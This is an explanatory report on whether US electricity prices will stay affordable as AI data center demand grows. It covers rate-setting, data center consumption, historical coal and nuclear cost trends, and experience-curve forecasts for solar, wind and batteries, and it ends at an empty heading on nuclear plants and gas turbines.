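# Will electricity stay affordable as AI demand grows? Forecasting prices from past costs and market responses

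## What makes up the price of electricity

The retail price of electricity is what customers pay for each unit they use. It covers power plants, the wires that carry their output, and taxes and other charges. According to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), US electricity demand grew by only 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019, then by about 1.7% a year from 2020 to 2025. EIA attributes the faster growth to data centers, which are large buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models and support much of the rest of the internet. Whether their growth raises prices for other customers depends first on how costs are added to bills.

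### Energy and power

Household bills measure energy in kilowatt-hours (kWh). One kilowatt-hour is roughly what a small electric heater uses in an hour. A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which a plant can deliver energy or a building can draw it at one moment. The grid has to be large enough for the highest demand at any moment of the year, but household meters mostly record energy over a month. A customer who uses little energy over the month can therefore still add a lot to the cost of grid capacity by using it when demand is highest, while one who uses a lot at other times may add little.

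An ordinary data center draws 10 to 25 MW, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), while large AI sites can draw more than 100 MW. A site that draws 100 MW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 876 million kWh, about as much as 100,000 households. Wholesale traders quote prices in dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh), and dividing by ten gives cents per kWh. National totals are usually given in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to a billion kWh.

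### Generation, transmission and distribution

The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2026) divides the system into generation (the power plants), transmission (long-distance, high-voltage lines) and distribution (the local network that reaches homes and most businesses). The retail rate covers the costs of all three, plus whatever else the regulator approves, such as bill assistance for poor households.

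Generation is the largest part of the price of electricity. Electricity Forum's *U.S. Electricity and natural gas prices explained*, which credits EIA for its figures, gives 56% for generation, 31% for distribution and 13% for transmission. At the 2025 average US retail price of 13.63 cents per kWh, those shares come to about 7.6, 4.2 and 1.8 cents. These figures are only a rough guide because the split varies considerably between utilities. Distribution's share may well be higher now, since EIA found that utilities' spending on distribution has overtaken their spending on transmission and on production.

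Much of that distribution spending has little to do with AI. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026) reports that annual investment in local networks rose 160% between 2003 and 2023, to $50.9 billion. It attributes the increase to replacing old equipment, protecting networks against extreme weather and connecting renewable power. In Maine, repairs after the winter storms of 2024 alone cost Central Maine Power's average household customer about $20 a month.

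Customers pay very different prices for a kilowatt-hour. The annual figures below come from EIA's *Factors affecting electricity prices*, and the monthly figures come from its *Electricity Monthly Update*, released in October 2026.

| Customers | 2025 average, cents per kWh | August 2026, cents per kWh | Change from August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | 17.30 | 18.16 | +3.4% |
| Commercial | 13.41 | 14.47 | +4.3% |
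| Industrial | 8.62 | 9.64 | +7.3% |
| All customers | 13.63 | 14.87 | +5.1% |

Prices usually peak in summer, so August 2026 is best compared with August 2025 rather than the annual average. EIA calculates prices by dividing utilities' revenue by the energy they sell, instead of collecting rates directly, so the price per kilowatt-hour includes fixed monthly charges.

Factories pay about half the price households pay, close to the wholesale price, because power is cheaper to supply in bulk and at higher voltages. EIA counts data centers as commercial customers and estimates that servers alone used about 7% of that group's electricity in 2025. Prices vary even more by location than by customer type. In 2025 the average price ranged from 8.20 cents in North Dakota to 35.72 cents in Hawaii, which burns imported oil for most of its power.

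### How costs reach the bill

Originally a single company in each area owned the plants and the wires, and a state commission regulated what it charged. Much of the country still works this way, and the wires do nearly everywhere. The method is cost-of-service regulation, in which a regulator lets a utility recover its approved costs plus a return on its investment. Rivera Rivota and colleagues describe the arithmetic. The commission works out the rate base *B*, the value of the utility's plants, lines and substations minus accumulated depreciation. It sets an allowed rate of return *r*, and adds operating expenses *E*, which include fuel, maintenance and taxes:

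revenue = *r* × *B* + *E*

The commission then divides that revenue among households, businesses and factories, which pay it through fixed monthly charges and charges per kilowatt-hour. A hypothetical utility with a rate base of $2 billion, an allowed return of 7% and expenses of $260 million a year would be allowed to collect $400 million a year. If it sells 4 billion kWh in that year, the average price is 10 cents per kWh.

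Starting in the 1990s, many states moved to restructured markets, in which generators compete and are separate from the regulated grid companies. In these markets, a grid operator takes bids from generators and accepts them from lowest to highest, known as the merit order, until supply meets demand. The last plant needed sets the wholesale price, and every running plant earns that price, even if it bid far less. The last plant usually burns natural gas, as *Caught in the Current* (Donohoo-Vallett, King and colleagues, 2026) points out, so wholesale power prices closely follow gas prices. Wholesale prices can also change sharply within weeks. In August 2026, daily prices in PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern states and the District of Columbia, ranged from $37 to $150 per MWh, according to EIA data.

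The same extra demand can have quite different effects in the two systems. If a regulated utility has to run an expensive plant for an hour, customers pay for that plant's fuel, but the cost of everything else doesn't change. In a wholesale market, the expensive plant raises the price of all the power traded in that hour. In some regions, including PJM, a capacity auction also pays generators in advance for being available in a future year.

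Household bills reflect little of this hourly variation because most customers pay a rate based on average costs over a season. Electrical Contractor's *U.S. electricity prices expected to rise further in 2026* reports an EIA estimate of the 2025 wholesale price of $47 per MWh, or 4.7 cents per kWh, about a third of the retail price. This is less than the 7.6 cents for generation calculated above, probably because generation costs also include capacity payments and, in regulated states, the capital cost of plants that utilities own. The same estimate puts the rise in wholesale prices at 23% in a year, or about 0.9 cents per kWh, which would be about 7% of the retail price if every customer paid it in full.

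Customers pay some costs years after utilities incur them. Oklahoma's largest electric utility spent over $1 billion on fuel and power during a single winter storm in 2021 and asked its regulator to let it recover the money over ten years (Donohoo-Vallett et al.). Retail prices therefore partly reflect past decisions and weather, which makes them a poor gauge of how tight supply is today.

### Average and marginal cost

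Average cost is the total cost of the power system divided by the electricity it sells. Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. Most of the disagreement about data centers and prices is about which is larger.

Suppose the invented utility above gains a data center that uses 500 million kWh a year, a steady draw of about 57 MW. If the utility has plants and lines to spare, it needs little besides extra fuel, say 3 cents per kWh, or $15 million. Total cost rises to $415 million, sales rise to 4.5 billion kWh, and the average falls from 10 cents to 9.2. If instead the utility must build a plant and a line, and each extra kilowatt-hour costs 15 cents, total cost goes to $475 million and the average climbs to about 10.6 cents. In general, for total cost *C* and sales *Q*, average cost changes with each extra unit by

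(marginal cost − average cost) / *Q*

which is positive only when the marginal cost is above the average. Wiser (2025), in *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, a set of slides from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, sums up the position in his subtitle: "It could go either way". IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* takes much the same view. Growth can lower prices where a system has excess supply, and can raise them where supply is already tight and new demand forces new investment.

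The meaning of "marginal cost" depends on the period. Over a few months, the stock of plants is fixed and the extra cost is mostly fuel. Over ten years, it also includes new plants and lines. Two analysts can therefore both be right about marginal cost and reach opposite conclusions about prices. A lower average for the whole system also does not guarantee a lower price for households. If the data center in the first example negotiated a rate of 2 cents, its payments would not cover the fuel used to supply it, and other customers would make up the difference. To address this risk, some utilities have written large-load tariffs, which set special rates and contract terms for very large customers.

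### Three measures of affordability

The simplest measure is the nominal price, which is the price on the bill, not adjusted for inflation. By this measure, electricity is getting more expensive. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) reports that the average US price rose 5.3% in 2025, and Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues put the increase since 2019 at almost 29%.

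Most of that increase reflects general inflation. After adjusting for inflation, the Berkeley figures show that the price rose 2.6% in 2025, which left it 3% above its 2019 level and 6% below its 2010 level. Whether electricity has become cheaper or more expensive therefore depends on the starting year. Household rates have also risen more than the average. Since 2019, nominal rates have risen 33% for residential customers, 26% for commercial customers and 27% for industrial ones, according to the laboratory's breakdown reported by Utility Dive. After the same inflation adjustment, households are paying roughly 6% more, about twice the overall increase.

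The third measure is spending on electricity as a share of income. It depends on how much power people use as well as on its price, so a high price need not mean a high bill. In the summer forecast in EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), households in the Pacific states pay 26.25 cents per kWh and use 660 kWh a month, for a monthly bill of $173. Households in another region pay 15.27 cents but use 1,153 kWh, for a bill of $176.

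In the Berkeley figures, US households as a whole spend about 1% of their income on electricity, which is hard to call a national burden, but lower-income households spend over 5%. If prices rose 10% and use didn't change, the increase would cost households as a whole about 0.1% of their income and lower-income households at least 0.5%. Share of income is probably the closest of the three measures to what people mean by "affordable", but it also changes for reasons unrelated to the power system, such as wages, hot summers or the purchase of an electric car. Price data are also available far more frequently than data on household budgets, so most studies of data centers measure prices.

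### How much electricity data centers use now

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. The estimate multiplies the number of servers and other machines in operation by the power each one draws, then adds cooling and other overheads. It excludes cryptocurrency mining. The total is equivalent to an average draw of about 22 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts). The report assumes that data centers use about half of the grid capacity they request, which implies connections of around 44 GW. A planner who treats requested capacity as actual demand will therefore overbuild by a wide margin.

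Other estimates are higher. E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* cites the International Data Center Authority, a think tank, for a US figure of 256 TWh, or 6% of national use, and Canary Media reports nearly 313 TWh for 2025. Part of the gap arises because the estimates cover different years. US demand grew 2% in 2025, and data centers accounted for around half of the increase, according to IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Adding that growth, about 40 TWh, would bring the Berkeley estimate to about 230 TWh for 2025. That is fairly close to the 256 TWh figure but well below 313 TWh, which presumably counts facilities that the others leave out.

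The IEA estimates that data centers used 485 TWh of electricity worldwide in 2025, about 1.5% of total demand. Their use grew 17% that year, and use by AI-focused sites grew 50%. Data centers added 70 TWh, less than a tenth of the global increase of about 800 TWh, most of which was in China. In the United States, they account for half of demand growth, which is one reason why most of the evidence on prices is American.

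Electricity prices vary too much within the United States for the national average to tell us much. Rivera Rivota and colleagues found that real prices fell in 23 states and rose in 27 between 2019 and 2025, and data centers are concentrated in a few places, notably Northern Virginia, Texas and Ohio. A data center can be built faster than the power plants and lines that serve it, so a price spike in 2028 could be a poor guide to prices in 2035. Prices can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, as they did for storm-hit customers in Maine. Evidence could answer a more specific version of the question, such as this: in a given state or grid region, will the real price that households pay in 2030, and again in the mid-2030s, be higher than it would have been without the new data centers, and will lower-income households there spend a larger share of their income on electricity than they do now?

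## What past prices and production costs show

For most of the twentieth century, US electricity use grew much faster than it does now, and electricity became cheaper. The Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy* shows consumption rising from 6 billion kWh in 1902 to 1,642 billion in 1970, an average of 8.6% a year and about five times the recent rate. Fast growth therefore does not by itself make power expensive. It is more useful to ask why costs fell while demand grew, why they stopped falling, and whether the same causes could lower them again.

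### Real prices since 1890

Power Magazine cites an estimate from *The Economist* that real US electricity prices fell by an average of 6% a year between 1890 and 1920, a total drop of about 84%. Continuous official series start later. EIA's *Average Retail Prices of Electricity, 1960-2011* gives the real price for all customers from 1960, in 2005 dollars. For households, dividing the electricity index in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures* by the general price index in its *Personal consumption expenditures (implicit price deflator)* gives a real price from 1929.

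| Year | All customers, 2005 cents per kWh | Households, index (2017 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | – | 202 |
| 1940 | – | 194 |
| 1950 | – | 103 |
| 1960 | 9.7 | 91 |
| 1970 | 7.0 | 76 |
| 1985 | 10.5 | 103 |
| 2000 | 7.7 | 82 |
| 2010 | 8.9 | 101 |
| 2020 | about 8.1 | 97 |
| 2025 | about 8.3 | 109 |

The last two figures for all customers are approximate. They come from applying two reported declines to EIA's 2010 price. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues report a 9% real fall from 2010 to 2020, and *Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser, Barbose and colleagues, 2026) reports a 6% fall to 2025. Between the years in the table, EIA's series peaked at 11.0 cents in 1982 and fell to a low of 7.65 cents in 1999, but it never returned to its 1970 level.

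General inflation accounts for a lot of this movement. Between 1940 and 1950 household electricity rates fell only 5%, but other prices rose 79%, so the real price almost halved. In the 1930s rates fell by about a quarter, but so did most other prices, so the real price hardly changed. Regulated rates depend largely on what plants cost when utilities built them, so they tend to lag behind other prices, whether those are rising or falling.

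EIA's real household price fell 36% in the 1960s, while the Bureau's index fell only 16%. The most likely reason is that EIA calculates its price by dividing revenue by sales. Household use more than doubled in the 1960s, and utilities commonly charged less for each additional block of power, so the average price would have fallen even if no rate had changed.

They also give different impressions of the present. By the household index, 2025 was the most expensive year since 1946, yet the average price for all customers was below its 2010 level. Part of the gap is a real difference between households and other customers, and part comes from the inflation measures used. The figures from Wiser and colleagues imply that general prices rose about 48% between 2010 and 2025, while the Bureau's deflator rose 40%. Whether electricity appears to be at a record high or near a record low therefore depends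 on which customers are counted and how prices are adjusted for inflation.

### Why costs fell until about 1970

Coal supplied about half of US electricity for most of the industry's history, so the cost of coal power is a reasonable guide to the cost of generation. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, reconstructed that cost from 1882 to 2006. They add up operation, fuel and capital:

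cost per kWh = *O* + (*P* + *T*) / (*ρ* × *η*) + (*S* × *F*) / (*u* × 8,760)

*O* is the cost of operation and maintenance. In the fuel term, *P* is the price of coal at the mine, *T* is the cost of transporting it, *ρ* is its energy content, and *η* is thermal efficiency, the share of that energy the plant turns into electricity. In the capital term, *S* is the construction cost per kilowatt, and *F* is the fraction of it that the owner pays each year on a 30-year loan. The capacity factor *u* is the plant's output as a share of what it could produce at full power all year. Fuel has usually made up 50–65% of the total cost, capital 25–40%, and operation and maintenance 5–15%.

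The cost of electricity fell 90% between 1902 and 1970, from roughly 30 cents per kWh to 3 cents in 2006 prices, then rose 57% by 2006. The table shows how much each cause contributed.

| Cause | 1902–1970, cents per kWh | 1970–2006, cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal efficiency | −15.0 | 0.0 |
| Capacity factor | −7.0 | −0.1 |
| Construction cost | −3.4 | +1.5 |
| Operation and maintenance | −2.9 | +0.2 |
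| Coal price, transport and energy content | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Interest rate | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Total | −27.2 | +1.8 |

More than half of the long fall came from burning less coal for each kilowatt-hour. The first plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. By the 1960s the average was about a third, mainly because of hotter, higher-pressure steam and better-designed parts. Coal did not get cheaper over the period.

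Another quarter came from using plants more fully. Early power stations mostly lit streets for a few hours a night and otherwise stood idle. As customers bought motors and appliances, the same equipment produced more kilowatt-hours, so each one cost less. Data centers, which run day and night, could lower costs in the same way where there is spare capacity.

These shares are less exact than they look. Construction cost per kilowatt fell by a factor of 5.4, but the method attributes only 12% of the total fall to it, because plants were also becoming more efficient and more heavily used, and the joint effect has to be divided somehow. McNerney and colleagues also had no reliable data on operating costs before 1938, so they assumed these were 21% of fuel costs. Still, their total cost tracks the average price of electricity fairly well.

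### Where economies of scale ran out

Utilities also saved money by building larger plants. Using an earlier estimate of how cost varies with size, McNerney and colleagues calculate that larger generating units alone would have cut construction cost per kilowatt by about 41% between 1908 and 1970. The cost actually fell by about 80%, so size explains a large part of the decline but probably not most of it.

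In *Economies of Scale in U.S. Electric Power Generation*, Christensen and Greene (1976) fitted cost curves to US power companies in 1955 and 1970 to test whether larger companies still had lower costs. In 1955 nearly every company could have cut its average cost significantly by growing. By 1970 most generation came from companies on the flat part of the curve, where growth saved almost nothing, which began at about 19.8 billion kWh a year, or roughly 3,800 MW of capacity.

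Huettner and Landon (1978), in *Electric Utilities*, objected that this covered only generation, about half of a utility's costs, and ignored differences in fuel and in how fully companies used their plants. They ran their own regressions on 74 utilities in 1971 and found a U-shaped curve, with production costs rising again for the largest companies. Their coefficients imply that costs are lowest at around 1,400 MW, well below the threshold that Christensen and Greene found. A weakness of their method is that it assumes more about how companies can substitute one input for another.

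The two studies disagree about whether very large companies have higher unit costs, but both suggest that growth had stopped lowering generation costs for the biggest companies by about 1970. Few plants had pollution controls in 1971, so the controls cannot be the reason. Bernstein and Parmeter (2019) replicated the work with data up to 1996 and also found that the gains from size had shrunk. A utility that gains a data center today probably won't save much just from being bigger.

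### The reversal of the 1970s and 1980s

The real price of electricity for all customers rose 57% between 1970 and 1982. Thermal efficiency had stalled well before that. In the 1960s the average size of steam plants more than doubled, but the fuel they burned per kilowatt-hour fell by only about 3%. Physics limits a typical steam cycle to about 46% efficiency. Losses in the boiler, turbine and generator reduce that to about 32%, and the US average has stayed roughly there. Hirsh argues in *Technology and Transformation in the American Electric Utility Industry* that this stagnation left utilities unable to offset the shocks of the 1970s, and that most managers either did not see the problem or did not want to.

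The first large shock came from fuel prices. The 1973 oil embargo pushed up the price of coal, a substitute for oil, and buyers were also expecting a miners' strike. Between 1968 and 1978, the total cost of coal power more than doubled, with coal prices alone raising it by 64%.

But coal prices later came back down, and fuel explains none of the increase from 1970 to 2006. Construction costs explain 88%. They doubled between 1970 and 1987, only partly because of pollution controls. Sulfur scrubbers added about 15% to the cost of a plant, and cooling towers added about 6%. Slower construction, smaller units and falling productivity in the building trades also contributed, but much of the rise remains unexplained.

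Nuclear power did worse. Utilities ordered 131 reactors between 1971 and 1974. Construction costs, not adjusted for inflation, rose from about $150 per kilowatt in 1971 to over $600 after 1976 and over $1,200 in the early 1980s. High interest rates made the long delays even more expensive. Utilities canceled 63 units between 1975 and 1980. Nuclear costs have tended to rise worldwide, and *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) calls even a forecast of constant costs optimistic.

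Utilities had also planned for demand that never came. Annual demand growth slowed from over 7% in the 1960s to about 4% in the 1970s, but capacity kept growing by 6% a year, which left customers paying for plants they didn't need. *Electric Utilities*, a chapter held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, describes talk of possible shortages when reserves were already far above the recommended level. This overbuilding is probably the part of the period most relevant to AI, because utilities are again building for large forecasts.

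The surplus eventually helped customers. Real prices fell 30% between 1982 and 1999, even though US electricity production grew 2.4% a year from 1981 to 2002, according to EPRINC, an energy research foundation. Demand has grown more slowly than that in the 2020s. Existing plants, which customers were already paying for, could meet much of the new demand, and fuel and borrowing were getting cheaper.

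### A floor set by fuel

Construction costs fell for a long period and then rose, but the price of coal showed no long-term trend over 130 years. McNerney and colleagues think this is because coal is a traded commodity. If traders could foresee a price rise, they would buy and store coal now, which would raise the price immediately. They modeled the logarithm of each year's price as a multiple of the previous year's, plus a constant and a random shock. They estimated the multiple at 0.956, give or take 0.053, which is consistent with a random walk (a multiple of exactly 1), in which past movements do not help predict the next one. However, 130 years of data can't easily distinguish a random walk from a price that slowly returns to an average, so this result is only weak evidence that coal prices are unpredictable.

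Fuel costs therefore limit how cheap coal power can get. If construction became cheaper, fuel would make up more of the total cost, which could not fall below the cost of the fuel. Fuel is about 40% of the cost of coal power, so even free construction and operation would cut that cost by only about 60%. McNerney and colleagues expect the same limit for natural gas. Solar panels and batteries have no fuel cost, which is one reason forecasters use experience curves for them. On these curves, unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

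However, the floor can move a long way. Hydraulic fracturing, which releases gas from shale, made gas 44% cheaper for US power plants in 2011–2020 than in the previous decade, according to Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues. A random walk model allows for such a fall but can't predict it.

### Cheap gas after 2010, and its limits

Gas's share of US generation rose from about 24% in 2010 to over 40% in 2020, as utilities retired nearly a third of their coal capacity. Because gas plants often set the wholesale price, cheaper gas also lowered the price of power from other plants. S&P Global largely credits shale gas for restraining customer rates in 2015, when the average price fell slightly even before adjusting for inflation. Borrowing was also cheap, with ten-year Treasury yields averaging 2.3% over the decade.

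Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues add flat demand to the list, since utilities needed few new plants. But flat demand also meant that utilities couldn't spread their fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours, and real prices fell faster in the 1980s and 1990s, when demand was growing.

Demand is no longer flat and interest rates are higher, but the larger change may be in gas. The United States now exports large amounts of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which ties the domestic gas price to events abroad. Gas prices doubled between the summers of 2021 and 2022, partly because Europe was replacing Russian supplies, and the average electricity price rose 10% in 2022. When a fire in June 2022 closed the Freeport export terminal in Texas, which had 17% of US export capacity, more gas stayed in the country and domestic gas prices fell 40% in less than four weeks.

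Gas prices rose again in 2025, and Wiser and colleagues cite that increase as an example of how gas makes electricity prices volatile. EIA expected further rises in 2026 and 2027 before accounting for the war in Iran. The war has disrupted exports from Qatar, whose LNG tankers must pass through the Strait of Hormuz. A blockade there leaves Asian and European buyers competing for the remaining cargoes, including American ones. But once US export terminals are liquefying as much gas as they can, higher prices abroad cannot draw much more out of the domestic market.

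That protection weakens as companies build more export terminals. Export capacity has grown by an average of 1.7 billion cubic feet a day each year since 2016, and projects approved or under construction would raise the average annual increase to 4.3 billion through 2031. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues estimate that an expansion of about this size could raise domestic wholesale gas prices by as much as 22% by 2035. The blockade may therefore affect US electricity customers more by encouraging new export terminals than through its immediate effect.

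### Generation and grid costs moved apart

Cheap gas helped reduce utilities' spending on generation, which fell significantly after 2010, but investor-owned utilities' annual investment in distribution has risen 35%, or more than $14 billion, since 2019. This is partly because cable, transformers, switchgear and wooden poles cost 50% to 152% more than in 2019. Wiser and colleagues conclude that the grid accounts for most of the recent growth in costs and that additional supply was relatively inexpensive.

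California is the extreme case. Its inflation-adjusted electricity price rose from about 21 cents per kWh in 2013 to nearly 30 cents in 2023, according to EIA. Wildfire prevention and insurance accounted for 3.3 to 5.0 cents of the per-kWh rates that the state's three large private utilities charged in 2025.

Households bear most of the cost of local networks, because large customers often connect at higher voltages and bypass them. This helps explain why the household index has risen while the average for all customers remains below its 2010 level. Grid costs also limit how far cheaper power plants can lower bills. If generation is 56% of the price, a 20% fall in its cost lowers the price by about 11%, and a 25% rise in grid costs would offset this. Generation may not stay cheap either, since utilities spent $62 billion on it in 2025, 65% more than in 2019.

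### Extrapolating from 1970 to 1985

Suppose a forecaster in 1970 had fitted a constant rate of decline to EIA's real electricity prices for the previous ten years. The fitted line falls 3.6% a year, and no year's price is more than 5% from it. Extended to 1985, the line gives 4.0 cents per kWh in 2005 dollars. The usual statistical formula gives a 95% range of about 3.5 to 4.6 cents, but the actual price was 10.45 cents.

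A longer record would have made the projection more accurate, but it would still have been far off. The household index fell by an average of 2.4% a year between 1929 and 1970. Continuing at that rate would have taken it to 53 in 1985, when it was actually 103. Assuming no change would have been more accurate than either projection. Projections based on the years of rising prices were also far off. The average rate of increase from 1970 to 1982 would have produced a price of almost 21 cents in 1999, when customers paid 7.65 cents.

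The statistical range was far too narrow because it depended on the assumption that the same process would continue with only small random errors. Utility executives assumed much the same. Alexis Madrigal recounted in Grist (2011) that they had seen prices fall all their lives and expected ever larger plants, mostly nuclear, to keep lowering prices.

A long record is still useful for testing general claims. It shows that fast demand growth doesn't always raise prices and that electricity doesn't always get cheaper. It also shows how large price increases have been. In EIA's series, the largest rise since 1960 added 57% to the real price over twelve years. But the national price has changed direction only a handful of times since 1929, for different reasons each time, and that is far too few cases to estimate when it will turn next.

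Data on the components of cost can give some warning that a price trend may end. Thermal efficiency had nearly stopped improving by the mid-1960s, but the real price of electricity was still falling, largely because rates barely changed while general prices rose. An engineer who noticed this in 1965 would have had good reason to doubt that the real price would keep falling, but could not have foreseen the 1973 oil embargo.

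## Forecasting the cost of new power plants from experience curves

Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries are made in large numbers in factories and, unlike coal plants, have no fuel cost to limit how cheap they can get. Their costs have fallen for decades, regularly enough for forecasters to test methods of predicting them. How much this helps with electricity bills depends on whether the pattern holds in the United States and on how much of a bill cheaper panels can affect.

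### Wright's law

Wright's law, which dates from 1936, relates the unit cost of a product to the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

*c* = *c*₀ × (*z* / *z*₀)^(−*ω*)

Here *z* is cumulative production, *c*₀ is the unit cost when cumulative production was *z*₀, and *ω* is the experience exponent. Each doubling of *z* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*ω*), and the percentage fall is called the learning rate. If the learning rate is 20%, *ω* is about 0.32, and a tenfold rise in cumulative production multiplies the cost by 10^(−0.32), or about 0.48. A panel that cost $100 after the first million were made would then cost $48 after ten million and $23 after a hundred million. Costs therefore fall at a steady annual rate only while production grows exponentially.

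Something other than production may be lowering costs. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, treat production as a stand-in for things that are harder to measure, such as research and effort. Lower costs could also cause higher production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. The main alternative to Wright's law is a generalized version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two on past data and found Wright's law only slightly more accurate.

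If Wright's law holds, power plants built for data centers make later plants cheaper for everyone. But American solar orders are a small share of the global total. China alone accounted for close to two-thirds of new solar capacity in 2025, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026).

### Error bars for a cost trend

The error range on the 1970 projection of electricity prices was far too narrow, partly because a fitted line treats each year's departure from the trend as temporary. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat each departure as permanent:

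*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

In this equation *y* is the logarithm of cost, *μ* is the average yearly change and *n* is a random shock. Shocks add up, so errors grow with time. If the forecaster estimates *μ* from *m* yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error is

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*² / *m*)

where *K* is the typical size of one year's shock. The *τ* term comes from the accumulating shocks, and the *τ*²/*m* term comes from having misjudged the trend. With ten years of data and a 15-year horizon, the typical error is about six times a typical yearly shock.

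Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. They treated each year in the record as the present and used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs. Squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies, because years of fast or slow progress tend to cluster together. Once they allowed for that, the predicted spread of errors matched the actual spread well. Progress was somewhat slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though there are few data at those horizons.

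The test covered only technologies that were improving, so it shows how far to trust a falling cost trend, but not which new technologies will have one. Way and colleagues point out that the real cost of most technologies has stayed roughly constant.

For solar modules (the panels without the rest of the installation), Farmer and Lafond started from a 2013 price of $0.82 per watt and a historical decline of about 10% a year. Their formula gives a central forecast of about $0.15 per watt in 2030, with a 95% range from $0.02 to $1.13. They estimated about a 5% chance that the price would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. The range is too wide to be much use in planning a single power plant, but the forecast is strong evidence that prices will fall.

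Way and colleagues applied the same kind of error bars to Wright's law. They forecast levelized cost, which is a plant's lifetime cost divided by its lifetime output, both discounted to the present. For batteries, they forecast the cost per kilowatt-hour of storage. The forecasts depend on how much the world builds, so the table applies their exponents to a tenfold rise in experience. For solar and wind, they measure experience by cumulative electricity generated.

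| Technology | Cost in 2020 | Learning rate | Central forecast after a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | $57 per MWh | 20% | $27 per MWh |
| Onshore wind | $41 per MWh | 13% | $26 per MWh |
| Lithium-ion batteries | $310 per kWh | 21% or 25% | $118–141 per kWh |

The battery row has two learning rates because the paper's supplement lists two different exponents. In a scenario where the world stops using fossil fuels by around 2050, the paper's 95% range for the cost of solar power in that year is roughly $2 to $40 per MWh, entirely below the 2020 cost.

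Simple experience curves have predicted solar costs better than the large energy-economy models that inform climate policy. Way and colleagues looked at 2,905 model projections of how fast the cost of building solar would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell 15% a year. Many of the models assumed a minimum cost, and real costs repeatedly fell below it.

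### World costs and American costs since 2020

IRENA (2026) estimates the average levelized cost of new plants worldwide in 2025 at $44 per MWh for solar and $33 for onshore wind. These are 23% and 20% below the 2020 figures that Way and colleagues used. After inflation, the falls are probably larger, because the 2025 figures are likely to be in 2025 dollars. Under Wright's law, a 23% fall in solar costs corresponds to slightly more than one doubling of experience. The forecasts have held up reasonably well so far, but five years is a short test of a forecast for 2050.

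Solar power has recently stopped getting cheaper. Its levelized cost did not change in 2025, even though the world added more than 500 GW of it. In the previous year, its levelized cost rose 0.6% even as the cost of installing it fell by more than 10%. IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) attributes the rise to financing costs, capacity factors and the mix of countries that were building. IRENA expects further cost declines to 2035, but smaller ones than before. Batteries are still getting cheaper quickly. The installed cost of a four-hour utility-scale battery fell by close to 30% in 2025.

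American costs have gone the other way. The figures below come from the investment bank Lazard's annual comparison, *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026). They exclude tax credits and assume that developers borrow 60% of the money at 8% interest and raise the rest from investors who expect a 12% return.

| New US plant | Levelized cost, $ per MWh | Midpoint | Change in midpoint from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
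| Onshore wind | 37–99 | 68 | +11% |
| Utility-scale solar | 40–98 | 69 | +18% |
| Combined-cycle gas | 51–129 | 90 | +15% |
| Solar with storage | 61–156 | 109 | – |
| Gas peaking plant | 144–276 | 210 | +5% |
| Nuclear | 175–255 | 215 | – |

Combined-cycle plants also use the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine, and peaking plants run only when demand is highest. Solar's midpoint fell from $359 in 2009 to $36 in 2021, then nearly doubled to $69, between its 2014 and 2015 levels. Samuel Scroggins of Lazard told pv magazine (*U.S. solar LCOE on the rise, Lazard says*, 2026) that annual fluctuations are to be expected and that the 81% fall over two decades is the clearer trend. That is a fair description of the technology, but American solar has cost far more than its 2021 low in every edition since, which suggests that the rise is more than an annual fluctuation.

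Lazard attributes the rise to higher capital costs, interest rates, tariffs and repricing by suppliers. The effect of tariffs is clearest in batteries. The levelized cost of a four-hour US battery rose from $115–254 per MWh in 2025 to $210–292 in 2026, soon after installed costs worldwide had fallen by almost a third. Lazard says the cause is tariffs on lithium-ion imports, which have cut developers off from cheap Chinese cells. New restrictions on foreign suppliers are also pushing developers towards factories in Southeast Asia and the United States. An experience curve fitted to world prices can therefore underestimate what an American utility will pay, even if it describes the technology accurately.

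By contrast, the federal production tax credit cuts the cost of the cheapest solar from $40 to $16 per MWh, according to a Lazard estimate reported by Utility Dive. Taxpayers pay the difference, and current law phases out some of the federal tax credits.

The cost of permitting is harder to estimate. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports that permitting, politics and local opposition can delay renewable projects for years. Lazard lists permitting delays as a cause of higher costs, but its levelized costs generally exclude permitting and other development costs, so the table probably understates what developers spend. Neither source separates federal permits from state and local ones.

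### Nuclear plants and gas turbines

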